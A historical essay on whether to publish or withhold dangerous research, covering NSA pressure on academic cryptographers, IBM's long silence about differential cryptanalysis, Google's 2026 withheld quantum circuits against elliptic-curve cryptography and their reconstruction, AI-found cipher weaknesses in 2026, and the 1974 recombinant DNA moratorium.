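The NSA feared that foreign governments would learn from published cryptographic research that their own ciphers were weak, and would switch to ones the agency could not break. It also feared that researchers might publish a principle or a method of attack that applied to American codes. Those codes stay in use for a long time, as Wallerstein (1982) explains in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*. Some equipment in service dated from soon after the Second World War, and the agency was working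 on codes meant to last until 2030.

Boak thought foreign governments were more likely to improve their ciphers than American researchers were to endanger American ones. He also doubted that public-key cryptography would catch on, because it needed very long keys and an impostor could easily send messages under someone else's name. But according to an internal NSA history declassified in 2009, the agency regarded Diffie and Hellman's technique as classified, though it accepted that they had not used classified material (quoted in Corrigan-Gibbs, *Keeping Secrets*, 2014). The NSA's director, Vice Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, told Congress in 1980 that the government had already examined all the outsiders' ideas, usually some years earlier. His staff worried more about what the outsiders might find in the next ten years.

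### Warnings with little law behind them

In June 1975 a researcher funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports university science, told an official there that only the NSA could legally fund cryptography. The foundation's lawyers could find no such law. In April 1977 Boak and another NSA official, Cecil Corry, visited the foundation and suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency control over all cryptographic work. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) reproduces an NSF official's memo of the meeting. When the official replied that the lawyers had already checked, the visitors dropped the subject, remarking offhand that they would have to get a law passed. The foundation agreed to send them grant proposals for technical comment but would not accept reviews of the form "Don't support this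 but I can't tell you why."

That July a man named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University with several talks on cryptography. Meyer warned that the institute and the authors might be breaking arms export regulations, which covered cryptographic devices and technical data about them. He wrote as a member of the institute and gave only his home address, but reporters at the journal *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that he had acted on his own.

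Hellman had already tried to avoid a conflict by asking NSA staff which topics he should stay away from, but they would not tell him. A list would have revealed something about the agency's secrets, but without one even a willing researcher could not know what to withhold. McMillan and Abelson had been in the same position in 1940, when they published a step towards plutonium without realising its importance.

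Three days before the symposium, Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, advised Hellman that he could legally publish. Hellman recalled Schwartz adding that the university would defend him, but that if he lost, "we can't go to jail for you." Schwartz recommended that Hellman's students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig not present their own papers, since a long court case would be harder on them than on a tenured professor. The students wanted to speak anyway but changed their minds after talking to their families. On 10 October 1977 they stood on the stage while Hellman gave their talks, and the government took no action.

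Rivest had stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper after Meyer's letter, on the advice of MIT's lawyers. The pause did little to contain the idea, because *Scientific American* had described RSA in August and the inventors had offered their technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope. They received 7,000 requests. After reporters identified Meyer's employer and the NSA denied any part in the letter, the three inventors decided to present their work at Cornell and resume mailing the paper.

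The Invention Secrecy Act gave the agency real power, but only over people who applied for patents. In October 1977 a foundation affiliated with the University of Wisconsin applied to patent a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the Milwaukee campus. On 21 April 1978 Davida received an order forbidding him to discuss the invention with anyone except federal agents. The penalty was two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The order gave no reason, end date or method of appeal. Davida first heard of it by telephone, while several students in his office listened. He was supposed to name everyone who had seen his technical report, but the department secretary may have sent it to anyone who asked.

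Around the same time, the NSA obtained an order against Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle, who had designed a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios. Both cases caused an outcry in the press. The Patent Office lifted Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October.

Inman blamed the Davida order on middle managers, who had not realised that the material was already in print. He had approved the Nicolai order himself because his advisers disagreed and he preferred, when in doubt, to "err on the side of national security." He also complained that the publicity had helped sell the scrambler, since customers would assume that anything the NSA wanted to restrict was good. Secrecy orders applied to patent applications but not to academic papers, so Inman said there would have been no question of one if Davida had sent his idea to a journal. By 1980 the agency had only seven secrecy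 orders in force, six of them on cryptologic inventions from the 1930s.

Inman had meanwhile asked an internal panel what to do about publication. The panel advised against doing nothing and gave him two other options, seeking a new law or trying voluntary measures. He first sought a law similar to the Atomic Energy Act. According to the internal history, the bill was "dead on arrival" because Congress wanted to free American trade from Pentagon restrictions and President Carter's administration was wary of anything that might affect academic freedom.

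It might also have been hard to defend in court. In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the President's science adviser that the arms-export rules were unconstitutional where they kept private researchers from disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. The lawyers thought compulsory prepublication review might be constitutional if it had precise guidelines and procedural safeguards. Inman disagreed with them about the existing rules, but acknowledged in a January 1979 speech that he knew of no legal limit on publishing such work inside the United States. Boak later told his audience that the outcome would probably depend more on the good will of influential academics than on laws or money.

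### The Public Cryptography Study Group

Inman began seeking that good will in October 1978, when he gave *Science* the first press interview by any NSA director and asked for a "dialogue" with universities. The American Council on Education, an association of colleges and universities, responded by setting up the Public Cryptography Study Group. The NSF paid for the group, which first met in March 1980. Four of its nine members represented societies of mathematicians, computer scientists and engineers, including Davida for the IEEE's Computer Society, and a fifth came from the professors' association. The chairman, Werner Baum, had been chancellor at Milwaukee when Davida received his secrecy order, and the co-chairman, Ira Michael Heyman, was a law professor about to become chancellor at Berkeley. The NSA's general counsel, Daniel Schwartz, was also a member.

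Schwartz told the group at its first meeting that it would have to take on faith that published research could endanger national security, because the evidence was secret. None of the members sought a security clearance to examine it. In May they voted seven to one to consider some restraint on publication, without deciding whether it was desirable. Cipher Deavours, a mathematician who attended as an observer, complained that few members knew much about cryptology and that some had worked as consultants to the NSA. The House Committee on Government Operations objected that the public members had still not received the Justice Department's opinion by mid-September, though the NSA had known of it for two years.

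The agency's recent conduct gave the group some reason to be wary of its word. In 1979 Inman had called it "totally false" that the NSA had tampered with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a government-approved cipher for civilian use, to weaken it. A Senate committee had already reported that the agency convinced IBM, which designed the cipher, that a shorter key was enough. The internal history shows that the NSA had asked for an even shorter key than the one they settled on. The group did not know that IBM was also keeping a method of attacking ciphers secret.

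A dispute over funding broke out while the group was still deliberating. In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote to the NSF about research proposals from Adleman and Rivest. Wallerstein reports that the NSA thought open publication of the likely results would seriously harm national security, but Inman told *Science* that the agency simply wanted to pay for the work itself. Adleman refused the NSA's money because he feared it would classify his results. The NSF funded him in December, on condition that he report anything that might need classifying and delay its publication for up to sixty days while officials reviewed it. MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA whenever it sent them to other experts for comment. It objected when the NSF proposed similar terms for Rivest, and negotiated different wording.

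The study group considered requiring researchers to submit every paper on cryptography, as the NSA defined the subject, before publication. It rejected this partly because members felt they had not been able to judge how much secrecy was needed. They also thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary system. A draft from September 1980 still allowed the government to try to restrain publication if the NSA and an author could not agree. The version the group approved in January 1981, as a two-year trial, let authors and publishers ignore both the invitation to submit a paper and any changes the NSA requested.

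Under this procedure the NSA would consult the professional societies and announce the research areas in which it wanted to see papers. Authors would send it their manuscripts at the same time as they sent them to journals. The agency would reply promptly and explain any request for a change, deletion or delay as far as it could without revealing secrets. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five people with security clearances, two appointed by the director of the NSA and three by the President's science adviser. The agency did not have to accept the committee's advice, and an author could still publish after losing an appeal, so the committee mainly offered a second opinion from people who could see the secret evidence.

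Davida was the only member to vote against the plan. He argued in a minority report that basic research was hard to separate from knowledge about working systems, and that a voluntary system might be the first step to a compulsory one. He also thought the government could cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary. The NSA, he wrote, should "perform its mission in the old-fashioned way: stay ahead of others." In July 1981, advisers to the NSF also criticised the plan as unnecessary and likely to damage American research.

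The professional societies gave voluntary review only limited support. The American Mathematical Society publicised the NSA's requests for papers without endorsing them. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main society for computer scientists, encouraged its authors to submit their work but did not check whether they had. Journal editors had sent doubtful papers to Breit's committee, but the NSA had to rely on authors to submit their own work to an intelligence agency in peacetime.

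### Forty-six papers

Many authors submitted papers for review. By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found that two had implications for national security. Wallerstein says everyone involved was satisfied with how those two cases were settled. Landau, writing about two years after the study group's report, counts 35 papers and says the agency suggested "minor changes" to two. Wallerstein estimated that the field had a few dozen researchers and produced fewer than a hundred papers a year, so the agency was probably seeing a substantial share of them.

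These figures are good evidence that the NSA did not use the procedure to suppress research wholesale, but much weaker evidence that the review prevented any harm. Perhaps very little of the research was dangerous, but authors with sensitive results may also have chosen not to submit them. The agency also had a reason to request few changes, because each request would reveal which part of the paper mattered.

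The NSA was not entirely satisfied. It worried most that a "blockbuster", a paper reporting a radical breakthrough, might get past review and do serious damage. The chance of one would grow as more researchers entered the field. Simultaneous submission to the agency and a journal added to the risk, because referees could read the paper before the agency replied. Researchers also talked about their work long before they wrote it up. Hellman said that if a law stopped them from publishing, they would "give 100 talks" before submitting anything.

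A low rate of objections would not be very reassuring if a single paper could do most of the damage. The agency had already failed to recognise one important project in advance when it reviewed and approved an earlier NSF grant that Rivest used to develop RSA. According to the internal history, his proposal was so general that the agency "did not spot the threat".

Accounts differ on how the arrangement ended. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" after about a decade because of an explosion in the uses of cryptography. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) states that the procedure was still in effect, that the NSA had requested only a few changes and that academic research had apparently suffered no lasting harm. Both could be true if nobody formally abolished the procedure but fewer authors used it over time. Inman's explanation fits Wallerstein's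 1982 warning that the system suited a small field in which most researchers knew one another, problem papers were rare and the reviewing agency understood the work. The field stopped being small once banks, software companies and telephone manufacturers all needed cryptography.

The NSA had other ways to influence civilian cryptography. It got the Office of Naval Research to agree to coordinate its grants with the agency, and it tried to keep the strongest ciphers out of the national standards that manufacturers followed. Corrigan-Gibbs considers its influence over standards particularly effective. Manufacturers were reluctant to build a cipher that was not in the standards, even if it had been published in a journal.

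### Hellman and Inman on the danger of weak ciphers

In his 1977 memo to Stanford's lawyer, Hellman acknowledged that secrecy about ciphers had helped the Allies in the Second World War. But businesses in the 1940s did not keep their records on computers or send them over telephone lines. He argued that poor commercial cryptography had itself become a threat to national security, because it left the country's economy and its citizens' privacy exposed.

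By 1980 he had developed this into an argument that the United States, as the most computerised country in the world, had the most to lose from weak ciphers, while the Soviet Union had the most to gain. He thought that only third-world countries still lacked secure equipment and that even they were catching up. He cited the historian David Kahn's estimate that the NSA could break only 4 per cent of the traffic it intercepted. Kahn was guessing from outside the agency, and even a small percentage of messages could include some very valuable ones. Inman said there were documented instances in which publication had caused the country to lose vital information, but that he could describe them only to the intelligence committees.

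The harm from weak civilian protection was easier to demonstrate. Landau gives the example of the Soviet Union, which used information from intercepted telephone calls to and from the Department of Agriculture to help it make record purchases of American grain in 1972 and 1973. *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography* (Walling, Parker and Wood, 1981), a study for the Commerce Department, concluded that civilians needed high-quality cryptography for electronic payments, trade secrets and confidential records. It conceded that meeting this need might jeopardise some of the national security system's existing practices.

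Even inside the NSA, Boak saw some merit in the argument. Most military voice communications were still unprotected, so cheap commercial equipment might be a net gain for the government even if it was less secure than the agency's own. But he noted that few customers were rushing to buy DES-based equipment, years after the government had approved DES.

Inman later said his worst fears had not come true because, although good ciphers became available, for a long time hardly anyone outside governments wanted them. Foreign targets therefore encrypted less of their traffic than the NSA had predicted. The slow demand weakens the case for having restricted the research, but it also delayed the public benefits Hellman expected.

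By 2014 Inman was as worried about the security of civilian computers as Hellman had been in the 1970s. When Corrigan-Gibbs asked whether he would make the same decisions again, Inman said he would instead have wanted to know how quickly the researchers could produce systems to protect companies' and the government's information. He cited the theft of parts of the F-35 fighter's design as an example of the harm poor security outside government could do. With decades of hindsight, he had come to think the NSA took too narrow a view when it considered only what its own eavesdroppers might lose, though his answer does not show that publication did the agency no harm.

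Hellman was also unhappy with how he had behaved. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that at the height of the dispute he had stopped trying to work out what was right and had listened to his ego. He thought, "Forget about what's right", because he would never have more influence on society. He recognised how dangerous this was only when he saw *The Day After Trinity*, a documentary about the scientists who built the atomic bomb. Steven Aftergood, who studies government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, says that anyone who has made a breakthrough wants people to know about it, and so cannot judge neutrally whether to publish. This bias is a good reason to want a second opinion on a decision like Hellman's, but it does not make his argument about weak ciphers wrong. Inman eventually accepted much of that argument, although his job had given him strong reasons to resist it.

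## Two companies that withheld an attack on ciphers: IBM in 1974 and Google in 2026

While the NSA was asking academics to submit their papers, IBM was keeping quiet about a technique now called differential cryptanalysis. A team at the company knew of it by 1974 and used it to strengthen DES, the government-approved civilian cipher, but did not discuss it publicly for about eighteen years. In March 2026 Google's quantum computing group also withheld an attack on a widely used form of cryptography, but it announced that it had the attack and published a mathematical proof to support the claim. A French researcher published a comparable attack about two months later.

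### Following a difference through DES

In the early 1970s, IBM began the work that led to DES after a bank asked for a way to encrypt messages between its cash machines and a central computer. Coppersmith, a member of the design team, describes the cipher and the attack in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994).

DES encrypts 64 bits at a time with a 56-bit key. It splits the 64 bits into halves and scrambles them in sixteen rounds. Each round combines bits of one half with bits of the key by exclusive-or (XOR), an operation that gives 0 where two bits match and 1 where they differ. The results go into eight lookup tables called S-boxes, each turning six bits into four. Their output alters the other half, and the two halves then swap roles.

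An attacker tracing one message through the rounds soon loses track of its bits, because unknown key bits affect the input to every S-box. Differential cryptanalysis instead traces the difference between two messages. Suppose the six message bits on their way to the first S-box are 101100 in one message and 011000 in the other. Their difference, or XOR, is 110100. If the six key bits are 101000, the S-box receives 000100 and 110000, which also differ by 110100. Any other key would give the same difference, because both messages are XORed with the same key bits, which cancel out.

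The difference between the outputs does depend on the key, but some results are much more likely than others. In this example the S-box returns 1101 and 1111, which differ by 0010. There are 32 pairs of inputs that differ by 110100 and sixteen possible output differences, so in an even table each output difference would occur for two pairs. Coppersmith notes that only eight of the sixteen occur in the real table, and 0010 occurs for eight pairs. An attacker who sees 0010 knows that the S-box received one of sixteen inputs. An attacker who also knows the message bits can cut the possible values of the six key bits from 64 to sixteen, and more pairs of messages narrow them further.

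To break the whole cipher, the attacker needs a difference that follows a predictable path through most of the rounds. The probabilities of the steps multiply, so long paths are very unlikely. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, the Israeli cryptographers who rediscovered the attack, used a path that disturbs three S-boxes in every second round. The difference gets through those three as predicted with probability 7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32, or about 1 in 234. They found ways to avoid relying on the path in the first and last few rounds, so it had to hold for only twelve rounds, six of them with disturbed S-boxes. One pair of messages therefore follows the path through all twelve with a probability of about (1/234)⁶, or 1 in 1.6 × 10¹⁴.

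The two published figures for how much data the attack needs agree. Biham and Shamir (1993), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, give 2⁴⁷ chosen messages (about 1.4 × 10¹⁴), and Coppersmith gives more than 10¹⁵ bytes. Each message is eight bytes long, so 2⁴⁷ messages come to about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes. The attacker also has to get the victim's own machine to encrypt all of this under the secret key, which would take more than 35 years at a million bytes a second. Trying all 2⁵⁶ keys takes more computation, but attackers can do it on their own hardware, so Coppersmith did not regard differential cryptanalysis as a practical threat to DES.

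IBM's team had deliberately made the attack this difficult. Under one of its design rules, no output difference could occur for more than eight of the 32 pairs, so each disturbed S-box reduces the probability of a path by a factor of at least four. Other rules made a difference spread to more S-boxes in the neighbouring rounds, and one dealt specifically with the path that Biham and Shamir later used. Biham and Shamir found that almost any structural change they tried made DES much weaker, and they could break a version with eight rounds in two minutes on a personal computer.

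### The price of IBM's silence

IBM published the DES algorithm in full but withheld the design rules, because an expert could have worked back from the rules to the attack. Coppersmith writes that IBM decided this after discussions with the NSA, because disclosure would have weakened the country's "competitive advantage" in cryptography. He does not say who made the final decision, or whether IBM could have refused. The secrecy was meant to keep foreign ciphers breakable, as was the NSA's later review of academic papers.

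Outsiders noticed that the rules were missing, and many suspected a trap door, a hidden weakness that only the designers could exploit. In 1976 Hellman, Diffie, Merkle and four others studied the published tables and worked out several of the rules, but not the attack that explained them. The suspicion was wrong about the S-boxes, which were stronger than they looked. But it was reasonable, because the NSA had persuaded IBM to shorten the key and the designers could not defend their tables without revealing the attack.

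Meanwhile, other people designed ciphers without knowing that they had to resist differential cryptanalysis. Biham and Shamir used it against the ciphers FEAL, Khafre, REDOC-II, LOKI and Lucifer (IBM's forerunner of DES), and against the hash functions Snefru and N-Hash, which reduce a message of any length to a short fingerprint. FEAL's designers had described their cipher as better than DES in several respects, yet the Dutch cryptographer Bert den Boer broke its first version with between 100 and 10,000 chosen messages. Many of the later breaks worked only on versions with a limited number of rounds, so they do not prove that every one of these ciphers was useless, but they show that other designs lacked the defence IBM had built into DES. The NSA may have counted that as a benefit, but it put at risk the private data of anyone who trusted a weak cipher.

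Other researchers rediscovered the attack independently, and the secret came out in stages. Den Boer's 1988 attack on FEAL contained some of the ideas, and Biham and Shamir began their own work that year. In 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on eight-round DES at a conference without explaining how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990 in an attack on a newer version of FEAL, and Biham and Shamir's papers followed soon afterwards. Shortly before their book went to press, Coppersmith told them that IBM had known about the method all along. They asked whether it was the strongest attack on DES that his team knew of, and he refused to say.

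Secrecy had also cut the IBM team off from outside help. By 1993, within a few years of the first publications on the differential attack, an outsider, Mitsuru Matsui, had found linear cryptanalysis, which needs less text and lets the attacker use any text the victim happens to encrypt. One of IBM's rules gave only partial protection against it. Coppersmith described a stronger rule that would have given more, but he did not recall the team using it. If IBM had published in 1974, researchers might have found linear cryptanalysis much sooner, but foreign governments could also have fixed their ciphers sooner, which the NSA wanted to avoid.

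### Google's quantum circuits

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects web traffic, software updates, electronic passports and most cryptocurrencies. It depends on a rule for adding two points on a curve to get a third. A user picks a secret number k, adds together k copies of a fixed point P, and publishes the resulting point Q. An ordinary computer can't feasibly calculate k from P and Q, but in 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found an algorithm that would let a large enough quantum computer do so. No such computer exists yet, and anyone planning a defence wants to know how large it would have to be.

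Researchers measure the resources needed for a quantum attack mainly in logical qubits and Toffoli gates. Logical qubits are the machine's working memory, and each consists of hundreds of physical qubits that together correct errors. Toffoli gates are resource-intensive elementary operations that largely determine the running time. In March 2026, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues) reported two circuits, or sequences of operations, for attacking secp256k1, the curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. The lowest previously published gate count was about 200 million, with roughly twice as many qubits.

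The team estimated that these circuits could run on a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits, almost twenty times fewer than in earlier estimates. If such a machine did part of the calculation in advance, it could find a private key about nine minutes after receiving the public one. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might be able to redirect the money before then.

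Craig Gidney, a member of the team, had found the improvement about a year earlier. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) writes that he meant to publish the details, as he had for similar work, but met "pushback on the wisdom of publishing". He thought it unlikely that anyone would build a capable quantum computer within years, but put the chance above 10 per cent. If that happened, hardware companies in particular might not replace their vulnerable cryptography in time. As a compromise, the team published the computing resources the attack needs, with a proof, and withheld the circuits.

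Babbush and colleagues defended this as a form of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw warns whoever can fix it before telling the public. Embargoes on software flaws usually last a few months, but finders often wait longer when a flaw is hard to fix, and the team argued that flaws in elliptic-curve cryptography certainly are. They also thought hiding the resources the attack needs would be dangerous, because people who overestimated them would put off replacing their systems. They gave no date for releasing the circuits.

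The value of cryptocurrencies depends on public confidence, so an alarming claim without evidence could itself do damage. The team offered the proof partly for this reason. In the public announcement, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) said that Google had engaged with the US government, and they urged other research teams to disclose such results in the same way.

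### What the proof showed, and how Trail of Bits forged one

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that one has something, which does not reveal the thing itself. Google's proof concerned a circuit for adding two points on the curve, the step that accounts for most of the cost of the attack. The team wrote a program that took the secret circuit as its input and carried out four tasks:

1. It computed a fingerprint of the circuit, which tied the proof to that circuit and no other.
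2. It used the circuit's own contents to generate 9,024 random additions as tests. Any change to the circuit would change the tests, so Google could not simply choose easy ones.
3. It simulated the circuit on every test and checked the answers.
4. It counted the qubits and gates and checked them against stated limits.

A tool called SP1 then produced a short certificate that the program had run and that every check had passed. Anyone could verify the certificate without seeing the circuit. If a circuit gave wrong answers to more than 1 per cent of possible additions, its chance of passing all the tests would be at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 1 in 2¹³⁰. Shor's algorithm can still work if a small share of the answers are wrong.

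For the version with fewer qubits, the limits were 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates. The full attack performs 28 additions, each needing about 0.2 million more gates for table lookups. That makes (2.7 + 0.2) × 28, or about 81 million gates, within the 90 million that Google announced. The proof did not cover the estimates of half a million physical qubits and nine minutes, which depend on assumptions about future hardware.

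On 2 April the consultant Marin Ivezic praised the method on a mailing list about quantum-resistant cryptography, calling it arguably a stronger check than peer review for this kind of claim (Ivezic, 2026, *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*). Less than two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits produced its own proof, which passed Google's verification and appeared to beat both of Google's circuits, with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates.

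Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that the company exploited bugs in Google's checking program and had made no quantum breakthrough. The program did not check that each instruction in the secret circuit was valid, so a carefully chosen invalid code could make it perform a Toffoli gate without counting it. The forged circuit actually used almost six million Toffoli gates. The program also let an instruction use the same qubit as both input and output, which allowed the company to erase information. Real quantum circuits cannot erase information with ordinary gates, and much of the difficulty of designing them comes from that restriction.

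Google fixed the program, and the forgery did not affect its scientific claims. Still, for about two weeks a valid certificate had not been good evidence that anyone had a working circuit. Nobody would have believed in a circuit with no Toffoli gates, but a dishonest forger could have hidden only some of the gates and reported a plausible number. Trail of Bits concluded that such proofs still require trust, but in programming languages, compilers and proof software instead of scientific experts. Trail of Bits says it could find the bugs only because Google had published its simulator and clear instructions for generating proofs.

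### A reconstruction from published papers

On about 1 June, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria in Rennes, published circuits with resource requirements very similar to Google's, and their code. In *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), he declined to discuss Google's arguments for withholding and said only that he was following the earlier practice of making results fully reproducible.

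| Circuit for one point addition on secp256k1 | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

Schrottenloher's circuits use about 1.5 per cent more qubits than Google's and about a tenth fewer gates. The most demanding part of adding points is dividing one number by another modulo a large prime. Earlier designs did this with a form of Euclid's algorithm that tracks two pairs of numbers at once. The main idea of his design, which came from an earlier paper, is to run the algorithm on one pair first, record its choices as a string of bits, and then replay them on the other pair. This takes less memory.

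According to Gidney, Google's own team had published this technique four months before the announcement, in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. He said the team knew that anyone who read the paper could "put two and two together." He had not expected the secret to last the year.

Other people soon improved on both sets of circuits. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open contest in which more than a hundred people, working with AI agents, submitted increasingly efficient circuits to a public leaderboard. The contest scored each circuit by multiplying its number of qubits by its number of Toffoli gates. By 26 July the best score was 1.496 billion, just under half of Google's 2.993 billion.

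The contest task was easier than the full attack because it supplied one of the two points as ordinary data. A variant that would work in the full attack needs 1,162 qubits and 1.7 million gates. Those figures are still below Google's, but the teams count resources differently, so an exact ranking isn't possible. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote both the Google paper and the contest paper.

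### Gidney's case for publishing

Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher and concluded, "We should just publish openly." He gave three reasons why proofs of this kind are a poor way to keep a secret. Announcing a solution and refusing to share it attracts attention, and quantum computing is such a small field that publicity could increase the number of people working on a problem a hundredfold. A solution is also easier to find when people know it exists, because they don't have to worry that the search is hopeless. And criminals or governments can learn from the proof whom to threaten. Gidney thought it would be idiotic to publish such a proof if a capable quantum computer already existed and only the author knew how to drastically reduce the resources an attack needs.

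The first two reasons fit what happened, but the reconstruction does not clearly confirm either. Schrottenloher had the key technique in print, so a team that leaked less might have kept its secret longer. Open publication might also have prompted a contest and given the contestants a better starting point.

A stronger objection to what Google did is that its two months of secrecy protected almost no one, because nobody could have carried out the attack during that time. Nobody can use the circuits until someone builds a suitable quantum computer, so withholding them protects people only if the secret lasts until then. Google was aiming to replace its own vulnerable cryptography by 2029, and many blockchains may take longer.

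The cost estimates were useful to defenders from the start, as Google had intended. But Ivezic, who had praised the proof in April, wrote in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) that the community had needed Schrottenloher's open circuits in March, because security teams could now check the numbers for themselves. Trail of Bits wrote that in coordinated disclosure, the technical details usually come out about 30 days after a fix becomes available, and that defenders benefit from them. A proof can show that a fix is urgent, but defenders still need the details to be published eventually.

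### Why IBM's secret lasted longer

IBM's method went unpublished for about sixteen years, and Google's for two months. One reason is that fewer people were able to find IBM's. Hardly anyone outside governments and IBM studied ciphers in 1974, and even in 1982 only a few dozen researchers worked in the open field. Quantum computing is also a small field, but researchers had been publishing circuits for this problem since 2003, and a Chinese team released a related improvement within days of Google's announcement. AI agents have since increased the number of people who can contribute. The contestants' agents could read the literature, edit a circuit and test it automatically, so people didn't have to design every part by hand.

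Both companies left clues in print. The DES tables reflected IBM's design rules, and Hellman's group recovered some of those rules, but the purpose of the rules was not in the tables. Google's clues were much more useful because they included the central technique and exact targets for qubits and gates.

IBM also withheld the idea of its attack, concealing that there was anything to find, while Google announced its attack and withheld only the recipe. IBM could stay silent because it controlled the design of DES and could protect the cipher's users without telling them why. Google does not control Bitcoin or Ethereum, so it had to persuade other people to replace their cryptography, and it could hardly do that without revealing that the attack now required fewer resources. Complete silence might have kept the circuits secret for longer, but cryptocurrency owners would have gone on relying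 on outdated estimates.

### Attacks that AI models found in 2026

Later in 2026, AI developers faced similar decisions about attacks that their own models had helped to find. Anthropic published full technical details and demonstration code for an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack halved the scheme's effective key size. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that the company sent advance copies to government and industry and coordinated the release with HAWK's developers. HAWK was still a candidate in a standards competition, so exposing the weakness then could keep people from coming to depend on the scheme.

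Google DeepMind announced two attacks in November on RSA with 1024-bit keys, an old key size. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that one makes signatures easier to forge and the other makes keys easier to factor, while keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, writes that one forgery takes four billion queries and that DeepMind cut the amount of computation by a factor of 3.5. DeepMind thus disclosed the affected cipher and roughly what an attack would require. It had less reason for secrecy than Google's quantum group, because users of 1024-bit keys can switch to longer ones.

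Anthropic and OpenAI revealed much less. In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), they said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, describe their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not affect the new American standards for quantum-resistant cryptography.

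Rumours had started before the statement. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reported on 30 November that Germany's cybersecurity agency was examining claims that someone had broken 2048-bit RSA. Two days later the NSA called for faster upgrades. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) says that mixed messages from government and industry left even security experts unsure how serious the threat was, and that the prices of Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged. This supports Google's argument in March that alarming claims without evidence can themselves do harm.

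The companies' statement gave rivals fewer clues than Google's announcement had, but it also gave outsiders nothing to verify. Ferris (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI confirm weaknesses in internet crypto*, thinks withholding the methods is probably responsible, but is uneasy that a few gatekeepers are asking everyone else to trust a warning they can't check. Ferris also suspects that others will make such discoveries, because two companies made them separately. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to quantum-resistant cryptography in the first half of 2027, so the methods would have to stay secret for several months to protect even the companies that hold them.

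## Biologists who paused their own experiments: recombinant DNA and mirror life

Unlike IBM and Google, which withheld attacks they already had, a group of American molecular biologists in 1974 announced a possible danger in their field. They asked scientists everywhere, themselves included, not to do the experiments that might cause it. The technique and the reasons for their concern were public, so there was no secret to leak, but a single laboratory that carried on could have defeated the purpose of the pause. Influenza researchers agreed to a similar pause in 2012, and since 2024 another group of biologists has asked colleagues not to build "mirror" bacteria, which do not yet exist.

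### The Berg letter

Recombinant DNA is DNA joined together from different sources, often different species. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA with enzymes that leave matching ends, and to attach a piece to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium. The foreign DNA multiplies along with the bacterium, so researchers could get large amounts of a single gene from a frog or a fly to study.

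The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Nobody knew what might happen if a bacterium carrying foreign genes escaped. Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to investigate, and Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, chaired its committee. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, Berg had already given up a plan to put DNA from a tumour virus into bacteria. He was "really shocked" to find that other researchers were requesting plasmids for the same kind of experiment.

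In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They urged caution, but not a pause, with other animal DNA. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They conceded that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

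Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* states that the moratorium was "universally observed". Nobody could have ruled out a secret experiment, but the field was so small that anyone who tried one risked being found out. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Michigan Public (2025) that "a very tiny number of people" did such work then.

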